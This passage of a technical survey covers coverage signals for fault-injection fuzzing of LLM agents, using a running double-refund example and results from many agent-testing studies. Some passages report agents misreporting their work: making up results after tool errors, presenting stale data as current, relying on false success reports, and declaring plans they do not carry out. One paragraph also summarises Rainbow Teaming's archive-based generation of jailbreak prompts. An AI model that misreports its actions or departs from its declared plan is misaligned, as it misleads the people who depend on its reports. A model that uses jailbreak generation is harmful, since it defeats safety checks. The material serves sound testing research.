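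*Program State Abstraction* proposes learning the abstraction from ordinary runs. The fuzzer first collects rules that held in all of those runs, then distinguishes runs that break a rule from runs that don't. For refunds, the rules might be that an order has at most one refund and that no refund exceeds the price. Nobody has to write the rules by hand, but rules learned from a few runs can hold by coincidence. If every early refund was under $100, the fuzzer would treat the first legitimate refund of $120 as new.

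### Letting a language model choose the state

In *When Fuzzing Becomes Agentic*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) let a language model choose the abstraction. Their fuzzer, ASA-Fuzz, uses one group of model-driven agents to read the program's source code, decide which variables make up its state and insert code that prints them. Another agent writes the functions that mutate inputs. The fuzzer keeps an input if and only if it reaches a combination of these variables' values that no earlier input reached.

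The test used a chess program from a contest for automated security tools. The model chose the 64 squares of the board and the side to move as the state. It also wrote mutation functions that read the current board, such as one that finds a knight and moves it in an L shape. The program contains a planted bug that lets a white knight move off the edge of the board and overwrite part of memory.

| Result after two hours | ASA-Fuzz | AFL++ | SGFuzz | Fuzz4All (a model writes the inputs) |
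|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different board positions | Over 100,000 | Under 1,000 | Under 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Median number of effective moves per input | About 25 | About 3 | About 2 | About 7 |
| Steps between blocks of code (edge coverage) | About 450 | About 470 | Not stated | About 300 |

ASA-Fuzz found 929 times as many board positions as AFL++, although AFL++ covered slightly more code. Yin and colleagues think AFL++ spent much of its time in the code that rejects bad moves. The result is good evidence that code coverage can miss large differences in state, but it is a weaker argument against using code coverage for fault injection, where error-handling code is part of what the tester wants to explore.

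The experiment provides little evidence of how much the state signal contributed. ASA-Fuzz was the only fuzzer with mutation functions that used the current board to choose moves, and the experiment did not include a version with those functions but without the state signal. SGFuzz also tracks state but barely got past the opening, which Yin and colleagues attribute to its inability to write valid moves. The mutation functions therefore probably explain much of the gap. The number of board positions is also the quantity that ASA-Fuzz is designed to increase. Yin and colleagues do not report that any fuzzer triggered the planted bug, so the result does not show that reaching more states finds more failures.

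When progress stalls in ASA-Fuzz, a supervising model is supposed to work out why and then add inputs, rewrite the mutations or refine the state. Refining the state could fix an abstraction as coarse as the refund count, but the chess test did not exercise the supervising model.

The chess program is an ordinary program rather than an agent, and its whole state fits in 65 values. A company's database has no such obvious summary, but a model could read the list of tables and columns and suggest which ones to compare, and a person could check the suggestion before fuzzing starts. The abstraction would have to be much coarser than a full chessboard, because ASA-Fuzz built up a corpus of 34,697 inputs, more than the total number of agent runs in Li's study.

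### Using the end states that benchmarks record

Many agent benchmarks already compare databases, so a fuzzer may not need to build its own snapshots. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) compares the database at the end of a customer-service conversation with a goal state. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business cases and reports the fields that differ. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) also checks that the agent left protected records alone, and *STAGE-Claw* (2026) saves a snapshot of the final environment. Benchmarks mostly use this information to decide whether the agent passed, but a fuzzer could also hash it.

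A tester should first confirm that a benchmark's tools change the environment. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a simulated health-records system, MedAgentBench, in which write requests never reach the records. The software around the agent checks each request's format and reports success. Comparing the records before and after any run would therefore show no change.

A more basic problem with borrowing the comparison is that every passing run ends in an equivalent state. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that an agent in τ-bench can take many routes to the goal state and still be correct. Since the greybox loop files failures before it looks for novelty, a fuzzer that used this comparison to detect both failures and novelty would never find a new state among the passing runs. Its corpus would stop growing, and it would be little better than a blackbox fuzzer. The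 refund table shows the same problem, because only the first row is a pass. The final state can help group failures by their effects, but it is a poor guide to which harmless faults are worth mutating.

The fuzzer would discard Run B's fault because the run ends with one refund of $40, like a normal run. It would also discard a fault when an unsafe retry happens to do no harm. Suppose issue_refund times out before any money moves and the agent repeats it without checking. The customer gets one refund and the run passes, but the agent would have paid twice if the first request had gone through. Lia and Dipta record this behaviour separately from a retry that takes effect twice, which requires the log of calls as well as the final databases.

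Intermediate states contain some information that the final state lacks. *ToolSandbox* (2024) keeps a snapshot of its tool databases at every turn, which would let a fuzzer compare the order of states as SGFuzz does. If an agent pays a refund twice and then reverses one, the number of active refunds goes from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 1. A check of the final state might pass this run, but the sequence is new, so the fuzzer would keep the fault. Snapshots alone miss run B because looking up an order doesn't change the databases.

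A fuzzer can catch run B by recording the state at each tool call. Ba and colleagues similarly argue that, for servers, the state in which code runs matters as well as whether it runs. In a normal run, the agent calls find_order when there are no refunds. In run B, it calls find_order when there is already one, which is a new combination of call and state. Run A adds issue_refund with one refund already paid, and run C adds send_email with two.

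The lucky retry adds no new combination of call and state, because no refund exists at the time of either call to issue_refund. It does add a new tool transition, from issue_refund to itself. A fuzzer could therefore keep a fault if either the transition or the combination is new, much as AFLNet and SGFuzz keep inputs that reach either new code or new state. This would make the corpus larger, since random variation in either signal would be enough to keep a fault.

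## Error-handling branches in the scaffold

A fault in a tool reaches the scaffold before it reaches the model. When a call times out, ordinary code in the scaffold retries, gives up or passes an error message to the model, which can react only to what it receives. A fuzzer could therefore use the scaffold's error-handling branches as its coverage signal. Because a run either takes a branch or doesn't, nobody has to choose how much detail to compare, as they would with tool arguments or database rows.

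### Bugs between the model and the scaffold

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 actively discussed bug reports from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of them (8.4%), the bug appeared only when the model responded in a particular way and the scaffold mishandled the response. That share is small, but the other reports include many about ordinary software problems, such as networking and streaming.

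The scaffold largely determines what kind of failure a model's mistake causes. Of the 12 reported LangChain bugs in which a model passed an unexpected argument to a tool, 11 were crashes. Gemini CLI often returns the error to the model so that it can try again, and 13 of its 29 cases became loops of failed attempts. CrewAI showed the user a raw error message in 5 of its 7 cases.

*Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, an October 2026 study of ten popular open-source agents, measured how well developers' own tests cover this code. It defines LLM-dependent harness code as the scaffold statements whose data or execution depends on a model's output:

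LDH(A) = {h ∈ H(A) | ∃ s ∈ S<sub>LLM</sub> : s →<sub>d</sub> h}

Here H(A) is the set of statements in the scaffold of agent A, S<sub>LLM</sub> is the set of statements that call a model, and s →<sub>d</sub> h means that h depends on s, directly or through other statements. A line that parses a tool call depends on a model call, and so does a retry loop around that tool call, since the loop runs only if the model's output requests the tool. Code that sets up the connection to the model's provider usually does not depend on a model call.

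On average, error-handling code makes up 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches. Existing tests ran an average of 44.27% of those lines and 41.18% of those branches. Line coverage varied widely, from 5% in RD-Agent, a data-science agent, to 93% in the coding agent Kimi Code.

The study also made small changes to the code and checked whether any test then failed. On average, the tests caught 33.60% of the changes, a measure called the mutation score. About a quarter of the changes were in code that the tests ran, but no test failed. Reaching a branch is therefore not enough to expose a bug in it, so a fuzzer that covers every handler still needs a good failure check.

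The branches that matter most to a fault fuzzer are those that process tool results and those that recover from errors. They accounted for 138 of the 700 branch conditions that the researchers sampled by hand. Existing tests covered every outcome for only 25 of the 138.

The same study introduced HarnessTester, a test generator that finds LLM-dependent code no test reaches and prompts a language model to write a test for it. It also looks up the objects the code expects, so that the fake model responses in the test have the right structure. Of 250 bugs that developers had already fixed, HarnessTester caught 43 and the best general-purpose generator caught 2. Without help building realistic setups, HarnessTester caught 15. The researchers told every generator which function or class contained the bug, so these figures probably overstate how many bugs each would catch without that information.

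HarnessTester also found 122 bugs in recent versions of the agents, 88 of them new. Developers have confirmed 69 of the new ones. One was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. Browser Use masks passwords and other secrets before saving its history, but it missed any inside a nested list.

HarnessTester's results are good evidence that scaffolds contain many undiscovered bugs in code that branch coverage can help locate. They are weaker evidence that branch coverage is a good way to choose faults, because HarnessTester writes tests with simulated models and doesn't inject faults into live runs. A fault fuzzer runs the real agent, so it gets realistic setups without extra work, but each test requires a full run.

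### Recording which handlers ran

A handler is code that runs when something goes wrong. Standard coverage tools can record handlers along with every other branch. To record only the handlers, a tester can instead add a line at the start and end of each one that writes the handler's name to the trajectory. Chen and colleagues describe bugs that fit five common types.

| Handler | When it runs | A reported bug |
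|---|---|---|
| Retry | A call fails in a way that may be temporary | Gemini CLI did not retry after an empty model response and silently dropped the user's last prompt |
| Timeout | A call takes too long | Codex stopped a command but kept waiting on a second process that the command had started |
| Parse failure | The scaffold cannot read the model's output | LangChain crashed when a model replied conversationally instead of in the expected format |
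| Fallback | The normal method no longer works, for example because the history is too long | Codex shortened the history, lost the record of its own edits and drew up a new plan |
| Step limit | The agent has used up its allowed steps | Gemini CLI repeated a failing file edit until it reached the limit or the user stopped it |

The timeout bug in Codex is a reason to log when each handler ends as well as when it starts. If only starts were logged, the bug would look the same as a timeout that the scaffold handled correctly. With both logged, the fuzzer could detect a handler that started but never finished.

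A handler that runs suggests new behavior, but the failure check must still decide whether the run failed, because most handlers exist for problems that developers expected. Even an uncaught exception is weak evidence of a bug. *LOGICHUNTER* (Long, Zhao and Wang, 2026) fuzzed LangChain, CrewAI and LlamaIndex, and two developers who examined 1,000 distinct failed tests judged only 28 to be genuine bugs in the frameworks. The proportion could be higher for a fault fuzzer, because many of the generated tests misused the framework, which a live agent run would do less often.

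### What earlier fuzzers learned about error handling

The name of the handler is often too little to go on, since retrying find_order is harmless and retrying issue_refund may not be. Fuzzers for ordinary programs ran into the same problem. Jiang, Bai and colleagues, in *Fuzzing Error Handling Code using Context-Sensitive Software Fault Injection*, built FIFUZZ, which fuzzes a program's internal failures along with its inputs. It describes the failures in a run as a list of points where a call could fail:

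ErrSeq = [ErrPt<sub>1</sub>, ErrPt<sub>2</sub>, …, ErrPt<sub>x</sub>], where each ErrPt<sub>i</sub> is 0 or 1

FIFUZZ identifies each error point by a pair, ErrPt = ⟨ErrLoc, CallCtx⟩, where ErrLoc is the place in the code and CallCtx is the chain of function calls that led there. It makes the call at that point fail if the point's value is 1 and lets it run normally if the value is 0.

FIFUZZ first runs the program without failures and records the possible failure points it reaches. It then makes one of those points fail in each run. After that, it follows the usual greybox loop, mutating the list of which points fail by flipping one entry at a time.

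FIFUZZ found 50 bugs in nine C programs, while a version that ignored the chain of calls found 9. Jiang and colleagues explain why the chain matters using the example of a function that two others call. If a request for memory fails inside the function, it frees a block of memory and exits. This is harmless when the first caller calls it, but the second caller has already freed the block, so the function frees it a second time. A fuzzer that makes the request fail every time stops the program at the first caller and never reaches the bug.

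For an agent, the equivalent is to record each handler under a key that includes the tool and the stage of the run. A timeout on find_order before any refund exists is then a different event from a timeout on the lookup that follows a failed refund. The key should include only limited history, because including every earlier call would bring back the problems of comparing full tool sequences.

Later fuzzers follow the same general approach. *HuntFUZZ* (2024) describes two: iFIZZ uses the program's state at the point of failure to skip redundant faults, and EH-FUZZ guides its search by how many failure scenarios it has tried. *Fuzzing API Error Handling Behaviors using Coverage Guided Fault Injection* (Sharma, Tanksalkar and colleagues) applies coverage guidance to how programs handle errors from the APIs they call.

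Of the 46 error-handling bugs FIFUZZ found, 42 needed only one failure, which suggests that a sophisticated signal is often unnecessary. The refund agent makes four calls in a normal run, so trying six types of fault on each takes 24 runs and requires no coverage signal. A signal becomes more useful when faults have settings, such as the length of a delay, or when one fault leads the agent to make calls that never occur in a normal run. FIFUZZ checked for crashes and memory errors, which a double refund does not cause, so the share of single-fault bugs may differ for agents.

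### Handlers in the three refund runs

Runs A and B need a scaffold that passes the timeout on to the model, while run C needs one that retries by itself. The table also includes the harmless case in which find_order times out and the scaffold repeats the lookup.

| Run | Handlers that ran | New after a normal run? |
|---|---|---|
| A (model retries) | Timeout on issue_refund, error passed to model | Yes |
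| B (model checks first) | Timeout on issue_refund, error passed to model | Yes, but identical to run A |
| C (scaffold retries) | Timeout on issue_refund, automatic retry | Yes |
| Harmless lookup | Timeout on find_order, automatic retry | Yes |

Handler coverage does best in the last row, where it keeps the fault behind the harmless lookup, which is one edit away from run C. Tool sequences and final database states both miss that fault.

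Branch coverage does worst on runs A and B. The scaffold does exactly the same thing in both, and the important difference comes afterwards, when one model pays again and the other checks first. Zhang and colleagues object that branches do not represent an agent's behaviour, and they are right about these two runs. Their objection is much weaker for run C, where the scaffold makes the second payment.

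Handler coverage and tool sequences provide mostly different information. Handler coverage shows which parts of the scaffold a fault has exercised, which a tester needs to find bugs like run C. Finding bugs like run A requires tool sequences, which show what the model decided to do. A fuzzer can record both and keep a fault if it produces new handler coverage or a new tool sequence.

The division is not always clear, because a change to the scaffold can often prevent a bad decision by the model. Run A is the model's mistake, but a scaffold that attached the same idempotency key to both requests would stop the second payment. Developers disagree about such cases. One user reported that Codex had overwritten their edits to a file and suggested that the scaffold check the file's version first. An OpenAI developer replied that they had tried this and that the problem needed fixing in the model.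 Developers merged a scaffold fix for 62 of Chen and colleagues' 255 bugs and blamed the model for 39. Most of the rest had no clear resolution.

### Bad data that raises no error

Handler coverage misses faults that don't trigger an error. A stale order record, for example, arrives on time and in the right format, so the scaffold passes it to the model like any other result. No handler runs, and the log is identical to that of a normal run.

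Agents also appear to cope worse with this kind of fault. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) recorded each agent's normal run, then repeated it with one tool response changed. They tested five model-scaffold combinations on 12 fault types, with ten scenarios each. The table covers the eight types that involve tool errors or bad data.

| Fault | Mean passes out of ten | What the agent had to do to pass |
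|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 | Acknowledge it and not make up a result |
| Server error | 9.4 | Report the error and not make up a value |
| Permission denied | 8.8 | Report it and not work around it |
| Renamed or missing field | 10.0 | Notice the mismatch |
| Stale data | 5.0 | Say that the data may be out of date |
| Two contradictory results | 5.2 | Mention the conflict and not just pick one |
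| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | Notice that it is off topic |
| Empty result with no error | 4.2 | Treat it as missing information, not as a "no" |

Agents passed 92% of the runs with explicit errors and 47.5% of those with bad data. A pass means that the agent handled the fault honestly, whether or not it finished the task, so an agent that reports a timeout and stops has passed. The table therefore shows that agents notice explicit errors much more reliably than bad data, but not that they recover from them.

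One scenario asked for the current population of India. The altered response gave the 2011 census count of 1.21 billion, with the year in a separate field. Three of the five setups presented the 2011 figure as current. The other two gave the 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion.

The size of the gap is uncertain. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and adapted most of the tool-error ones from an existing benchmark, so the two groups may differ in difficulty. The results also vary between runs. Llama 3.3 passed five of ten permission errors in the main comparison and three when they ran it again as a baseline. Four of the five setups used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, did better on bad data but still passed only 29 of 40 of those runs, compared with 39 of 40 with tool errors.

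When Mazumder and Lia added a retry handler to Llama's scaffold, its passes on timeouts rose from three to ten, while its passes on stale data fell from four to three. Repeating a call can recover an answer lost to a timeout, but it doesn't correct stale data. Retries can also issue the same refund more than once, which these scores would miss because the pass rule for timeouts checks what the agent claims, not how many times a refund went through.

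Stricter validation in the scaffold does not necessarily help. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) injected four kinds of false information into simulated airline and retail services. They moved a return flight's date, changed a payment category, swapped the option on an ordered item, or blocked a change to a reservation while reporting success. All four left the format of the tool responses intact, so a validator that checked the format flagged none of 120 faulty runs, and a handler attached to it would never have run.

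### A ladder of fault events

A fuzzer can handle silent faults by tracking what happened to the fault instead of which code ran. He et al. reconstruct this from the trajectory by marking three steps. T<sub>F</sub> is the step at which the false information reaches the agent. T<sub>S</sub> is the first later step at which the agent uses the affected fact in a message or tool call. T<sub>E</sub> is the step by which the agent has seen enough reliable evidence to contradict the false information. The evidence is in time if T<sub>E</sub> < T<sub>S</sub>, late if T<sub>S</sub> < T<sub>E</sub> < ∞, and absent if T<sub>E</sub> = ∞.

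The blocked reservation change is the closest to a silent payment fault. The tool reports success, but a later lookup would show the old reservation. He et al. injected the fault only in tasks the model had already completed without it. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs.

| When the agent saw contradicting evidence | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false report |
|---|---|---|
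| Before using the information | 57 | 17 |
| After using it | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

The error depended mostly on whether the agent reread the reservation in time, and models differed greatly in how often they did. GPT-5.6 Luna reread it in time in all 29 of its runs and made the error once, while DeepSeek V4 Pro never reread it in 30 runs and made the error every time. When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation, timely checks fell from 54 of 115 runs to none, and the error rate rose from 66% to 100%.

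An agent may see evidence of a fault and not use it. In the fault that changed a return flight's date, the same response still showed the outbound flight, which made the new return date impossible. The agents relied on the false date in all 149 runs.

These measurements suggest a ladder of four events that a fuzzer could record for each fault:

1. The fault fired.
2. The agent saw its effect.
3. Later evidence contradicted what the agent had seen.
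4. The agent acted on that evidence.

The first event is worth recording because a mutated fault may never fire. This happens, for example, when the fuzzer attaches a timeout to the second call to issue_refund and the agent makes only one call. Anything new in that run is false novelty because the fault did not cause it, so the fuzzer can discard the fault without further analysis.

The ladder separates all three refund runs if its third event is changed to evidence that shows what happened, because a timeout leaves the agent uncertain rather than giving it false information. Run C reaches only the first event because the scaffold hides the timeout from the model. Run A reaches the second because the model sees the timeout but pays again without checking what happened. Run B reaches the fourth.

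The ladder also identifies the lucky retry, in which the agent repeats a refund without checking whether the first attempt moved any money, and it had not. That run passes the failure check but stops at the second event, so its fault is a good one to mutate.

The first two events are easy to record because the wrapper can log whether it injected the fault, and the trajectory contains whatever the model received. The other two need a rule for each type of fault. For the refund timeout, ordinary code can check for the evidence, which is a later lookup showing whether the refund exists, and check that the agent acted on it by issuing another refund only if the first was missing.

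Other faults show up only in what the agent writes, as when it tells a customer that a flight has changed. In a test by He and colleagues, a language model was given the rule for each fault and asked to read such trajectories. It caught 83% of the runs in which the agent had relied on the false information, but identified the exact step where this began in only 49%. It also wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 faulty runs it judged in which the agent had not relied on that information.

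## Plan changes and behaviour labels given by a judge model

Some differences between runs appear in neither the tool log nor the database. Suppose two refund agents both follow the tool sequence of run B. The refund times out, they call find_order, and they send the email. One looks up the order to check whether the refund exists. The other looks it up only to get the customer's email address and never reads the refund status. Their tool calls, final databases and handler logs can all match. But if the fault is changed slightly, so that the refund fails before any money moves, the first agent finds no refund and issues one, while the second tells the customer that the money is on its way.

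Conversely, different tool sequences can reflect the same behaviour. An agent with both a find_order and a list_payments tool could use either one to check for the refund. A fuzzer that compares tool sequences would keep a fault for each sequence, although the agent did the same thing both times.

A signal about meaning could get both examples right. A fuzzer could take this signal from the agent's plan, or from labels that a judge model assigns after reading the trajectory. Both methods require interpreting the run, which can introduce errors that a list of tool calls would not.

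### Where the plan comes from

Many coding agents keep a to-do list through a tool, so their plans are easy to log. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a scaffold in which each item has a title, a description and a status. When a user approves a plan, the scaffold copies the plan's steps into the list. A prompt in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tells the model to send the complete list with every update, which lets a fuzzer compare each version with the previous one.

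Comparing the text of plan items would make many unchanged items look new. *Sema Code* (2026) notes that models tend to reword items that have not changed, for example from "Refactoring auth module" to "Refactor authentication module". Its scaffold gives each item an identifier and keeps the original wording when only the status changes. This solves the problem within one run, but the identifiers do not carry over to the next, so a fuzzer still has to decide which items in two runs' lists mean the same thing.

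If an agent writes no list, a fuzzer can infer its subgoals from its actions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a coding agent whose instructions set out four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The rules count writing and running a new test as reproduction before the agent edits the program and as validation afterwards. Two people labelled 320 actions without seeing the automatic labels, and the three sets of labels agreed almost perfectly (κ = 0.99, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The sample contained only the first action of each phase in a run, which may have left out harder cases.

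A similar rule for the refund agent would label a lookup before the refund "find the order" and a lookup after it "check whether the refund went through". The rule takes little compute and always gives the same labels for the same trajectory. But someone has to write such rules for every kind of task, and this one would mislabel a lookup the agent made only to get an email address.

The remaining option is to ask a judge model whether the agent changed course. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, built two judges that nearly do this. One extracts the plan from the trajectory and grades it, and if the agent replanned, it also considers whether the new plan addresses the reason for the change. The other compares the agent's actions with each planned step. Both give grades, so their prompts would need rewording to ask what changed before a fuzzer could use them.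 Jia and colleagues could use these judges on only one of their three datasets, because the agents in the other two did not write their plans into the trajectory.

### Comparing two plans

Suppose the refund agent's normal plan is to find the order, check the policy, issue the refund and send the email. A fault can make it add a subgoal, drop one or change the order. Liu and colleagues have a score that responds to each kind of change. Let Φ be the set of planned subgoals, m their number, S the set of subgoals that the agent pursued, and i<sub>k</sub> the position at which planned subgoal k first appears in the run. Then:

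- Phase compliance is PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|, the share of planned subgoals that appear at all.
- Order compliance is POC = LIS(i<sub>1</sub>, …, i<sub>m</sub>) / m. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which here means the largest number of planned subgoals that first appear in the planned order.
- Phase fidelity is PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|, which falls when the agent adds subgoals.

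| Run | PPC | POC | PPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run B adds "check whether the refund went through" | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| The agent skips the policy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The agent sends the email before the refund | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Runs A and C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The scores are too coarse for choosing faults. If the agent escalated to a human instead of checking the refund, its phase fidelity would also be 0.8, and a fuzzer that had seen run B would treat the two runs as the same. A better method is to store the change itself, such as "added a refund check after issuing the refund", and to keep a fault if the change it causes is not yet on record.

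Run A scores the same as a normal run because the agent pursued the same subgoals and only repeated one. Liu and colleagues allow repeats on purpose, since a programmer often goes back to patching after a failed test. For a repeated refund to change the score, "issue the refund again" would need to be a separate subgoal. Looking up the order a second time before the refund makes the full tool sequence new but leaves the plan unchanged.

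A plan can also become more detailed without changing what the agent intends to do. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compared agents' plans with human plans. After the agents had explored a website and replanned, the share of steps that matched the human plan fell from 79.6% to 65.0%. The new plans tended to split steps more finely, and agents completed more subgoals with them. A fuzzer that matched steps one to one would therefore count several new subgoals when an agent had only written the old plan in more detail. The fuzzer should let several small steps match one large step. Writing plans in PDDL, a formal planning language, avoided the extra splitting, but the share of missing steps rose from 2.2% to 14.5%.

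### Whether agents do what they plan

A written plan is weak evidence of what the agent did. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had agents write a plan and then do the task one step at a time with the plan in view. A rule-based checker then tested whether the agent's actions matched each step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. Across four benchmarks and three open-weight models, agents kept to the plan in 12% to 68% of runs.

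On a benchmark of web tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash was least likely to follow its long plans. It kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with more than ten. The test is strict, because one skipped step fails the whole plan and any action the rules cannot recognise counts as skipped. The true rates are probably higher, but still too low for a fuzzer to assume that an agent carried out its to-do list.

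In the refund example, an agent might respond to the timeout by adding "check whether the refund went through" to its list and then send the email without checking. A fuzzer that read only the list would label this run as cautious, like run B. The fuzzer should therefore count an added subgoal as behaviour only when a later action carries it out. It is still useful to record the unfulfilled subgoal as a separate event, because an agent that plans a check and doesn't carry it out is close to a failure.

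Agents also ignore plans that people give them. Liu and colleagues examined 21,120 runs with four models under eight versions of the instructions. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often reproduced the bug even when the instructions left out that phase. When the instructions moved reproduction after patching, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. Liu and colleagues attribute this to habits from training, which seems likely, since the models followed similar workflows with no plan.

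Departures from the standard plan were not reliably linked to failure. For two of the four models, successful runs followed the plan significantly more closely than unsuccessful ones. GPT-5 mini's successful runs followed it slightly less closely, apparently because the model skips steps on easy problems. The fuzzer can therefore keep a fault because it changes the agent's plan, but it should not treat that change as a failure.

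Agents often don't change course when they should, which complicates fault injection. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) injected tool faults at fixed points in 400 tasks. A retry could fix a temporary fault, but a permanent one required the agent to find another route or, if none existed, to stop. The table gives recovery rates averaged across the nine models tested, when the prompt warned them that tools might fail.

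| Fault | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| The tool returns an error | 81% | 38% |
| The tool returns a plausible but wrong result | 28% | 18% |

Permanent faults test replanning better than temporary ones, because a simple retry counts as recovery from a temporary fault. Agents failed to recover from permanent faults most of the time, even when the error was obvious. The models tested were recent in mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. But a fuzzer that relies on plan changes as its signal would get no signal from many faults that should have caused one.

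The scaffold also affects the number of plan changes. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), agents that planned one step at a time often repeated an identical call after an error or an empty result. With Gemini 3 Flash, 30% to 45% of tasks on two benchmarks contained at least one repeated call. When the same model planned the whole task in advance, the figures were 1.9% and 5.9%. A count of plan changes from one scaffold is therefore a poor guide to the count from another.

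### Fixed and open-ended labels

A judge model can label behaviour directly, without a plan, most simply by choosing from a fixed list. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) sorts an agent's next action after a failed tool call into retry, fix or stop. Ordinary code could assign most labels from a list that short by checking whether the next call has the same tool and arguments, so the fuzzer would need a judge only for unclear cases.

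MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, is a much longer fixed list of 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor verification of the result. To build it, people read runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and refined the definitions until they agreed (κ = 0.88). According to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), MAST's judge model matched expert labels with 94% accuracy and a κ of 0.77. *Ask Your Advisor* used the taxonomy on its own failed runs and found 87.5% exact agreement on the main failure mode.

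Those are good figures, but MAST is a poor list for choosing faults. The fuzzer needs labels for runs that passed, and all of MAST's labels describe failures, so it has none for Run B's careful check. Several of its failure modes require agents to communicate with each other, so they can't occur with a single refund agent.

Some MAST labels are also too common to be useful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, the label for repeating a step appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. A fuzzer would record that label almost immediately and gain nothing from it afterwards. The label for wrongly verifying a result was more informative, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

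With open-ended labels, the judge describes the behaviour in its own words, so it can report something nobody anticipated, such as an agent that avoids a broken refund tool by giving store credit. But it might describe the same behaviour as "checked first" in one run and "verified the payment before retrying" in the next, and a fuzzer that compared the phrases would keep both faults. The judge could check the existing labels first and add a new one only if none fits, but it could still misjudge whether one fits.

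A compromise between open-ended and fixed labels is to have the judge model write open-ended descriptions of a few dozen runs, which a person then merges into a fixed list. The judge labels later runs from that list, with an "other" category for a person to review. MAST was developed in roughly this way, except that people read the runs instead of a model.

### Labels tied to a written rule

*Skill Coverage* (Tan, Huang and Sun, June 2026) gives the most careful validation of judge labels for coverage. It measures how much of an agent's written instructions a set of runs exercised. These instructions were skills, reusable documents that tell an agent how to do a type of task, such as editing spreadsheets. A language model turned each skill into constraints of the form "When [condition], the agent shall [behaviour]", and people corrected the results.

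A judge model then compares one constraint c with one trajectory τ. If C<sub>c</sub> is the condition, B<sub>c</sub> the required behaviour and Obs(τ) everything an outside observer can see in the run, the label is:

- not covered, if Obs(τ) never meets C<sub>c</sub>;
- Pass, if Obs(τ) meets C<sub>c</sub> and satisfies B<sub>c</sub>;
- Fail, if Obs(τ) meets C<sub>c</sub> and violates or omits B<sub>c</sub>.

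Both Pass and Fail count as covered, since the run put the instruction to the test either way.

Tan and colleagues drew 359 constraint-trajectory pairs from runs of a single agent, Codex with GPT-5.5. Two people and the judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, each labelled every pair independently.

| Comparison | Covered or not | All three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 98.05% (κ = 0.961) | 95.54% (κ = 0.924) |
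| Between the judge and the human labels | 88.58% (κ = 0.770) | 81.89% (κ = 0.695) |

The people agreed so well that most of the remaining disagreement must come from the judge, not from vague definitions. The judge was wrong about coverage on 41 of the 359 pairs. That error rate may be tolerable when averaging over thousands of pairs, as Tan and colleagues did to find that five agent setups covered only 39% to 46% of the constraints. It is a bigger problem for decisions about single runs. Their tasks had about 61 constraints each, so at the same error rate the judge would mislabel about seven constraints per run, any of which could look like new coverage.

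The design itself suits fault injection well. For example, under the constraint "When a refund request times out, the agent shall check whether the refund exists," run A gets a Fail and run B a Pass. Run C is not covered, because the scaffold hid the timeout from the model. The lucky retry also gets a Fail because the agent never checked, even though the customer receives the right amount. A fuzzer that kept a fault for every new combination of constraint and label would keep the fault from the lucky retry.

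The agent that looked up the order to get an email address should also get a Fail, but the judge can identify this case reliably only if the agent's messages show why it made the call.

### Keeping one fault per behaviour

Once runs have labels, the fuzzer can limit its corpus to one fault per category. The idea comes from MAP-Elites, a search method that stores solutions in a grid called the archive, where each cell stands for one combination of features. The method picks a solution from the archive, mutates it, tests the result and works out which cell it belongs in. It stores the new solution there if the cell is empty or if the new solution performs better than the existing one.

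*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) applied this to prompts that provoke unsafe answers from language models. Its grid had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten risk categories and ten attack styles. It is the usual precedent for archives that rely on a judge model, but the method picks the cell before the judge is involved, then asks a model to rewrite an existing prompt to fit that cell. The judge only compares the answer to the new prompt with the answer to the cell's current prompt. It does this several times, in both orders, and the majority decides which prompt stays.

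After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked against each of two Llama models. A simpler version that ignored the archive and wrote each prompt from scratch did worse, and so did one that only mutated prompts within their own cell. This is good evidence that a varied collection provides useful starting points. A fault fuzzer keeps faults that caused no failure for the same reason.

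Samvelyan and colleagues chose the cell in advance partly because a classifier could put prompts in the wrong one. A fault fuzzer can choose cells in advance only for things it controls, such as the fault type and the tool. It could keep one fault for each combination of these without a judge, but that archive would describe what the fuzzer did and not how the agent responded. To sort faults by the agent's behaviour, it has to run the agent and then classify the trajectory, which brings back the errors that Samvelyan and colleagues avoided.

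One fault per behaviour can also be too few. An agent might check before retrying after a timeout in either issue_refund or send_email. If the archive has a single cell for "checked before retrying", the email fault could occupy it and keep out the refund fault, the one that can lead to a double payment. Defining cells by tool as well as behaviour fixes this but makes the archive larger.

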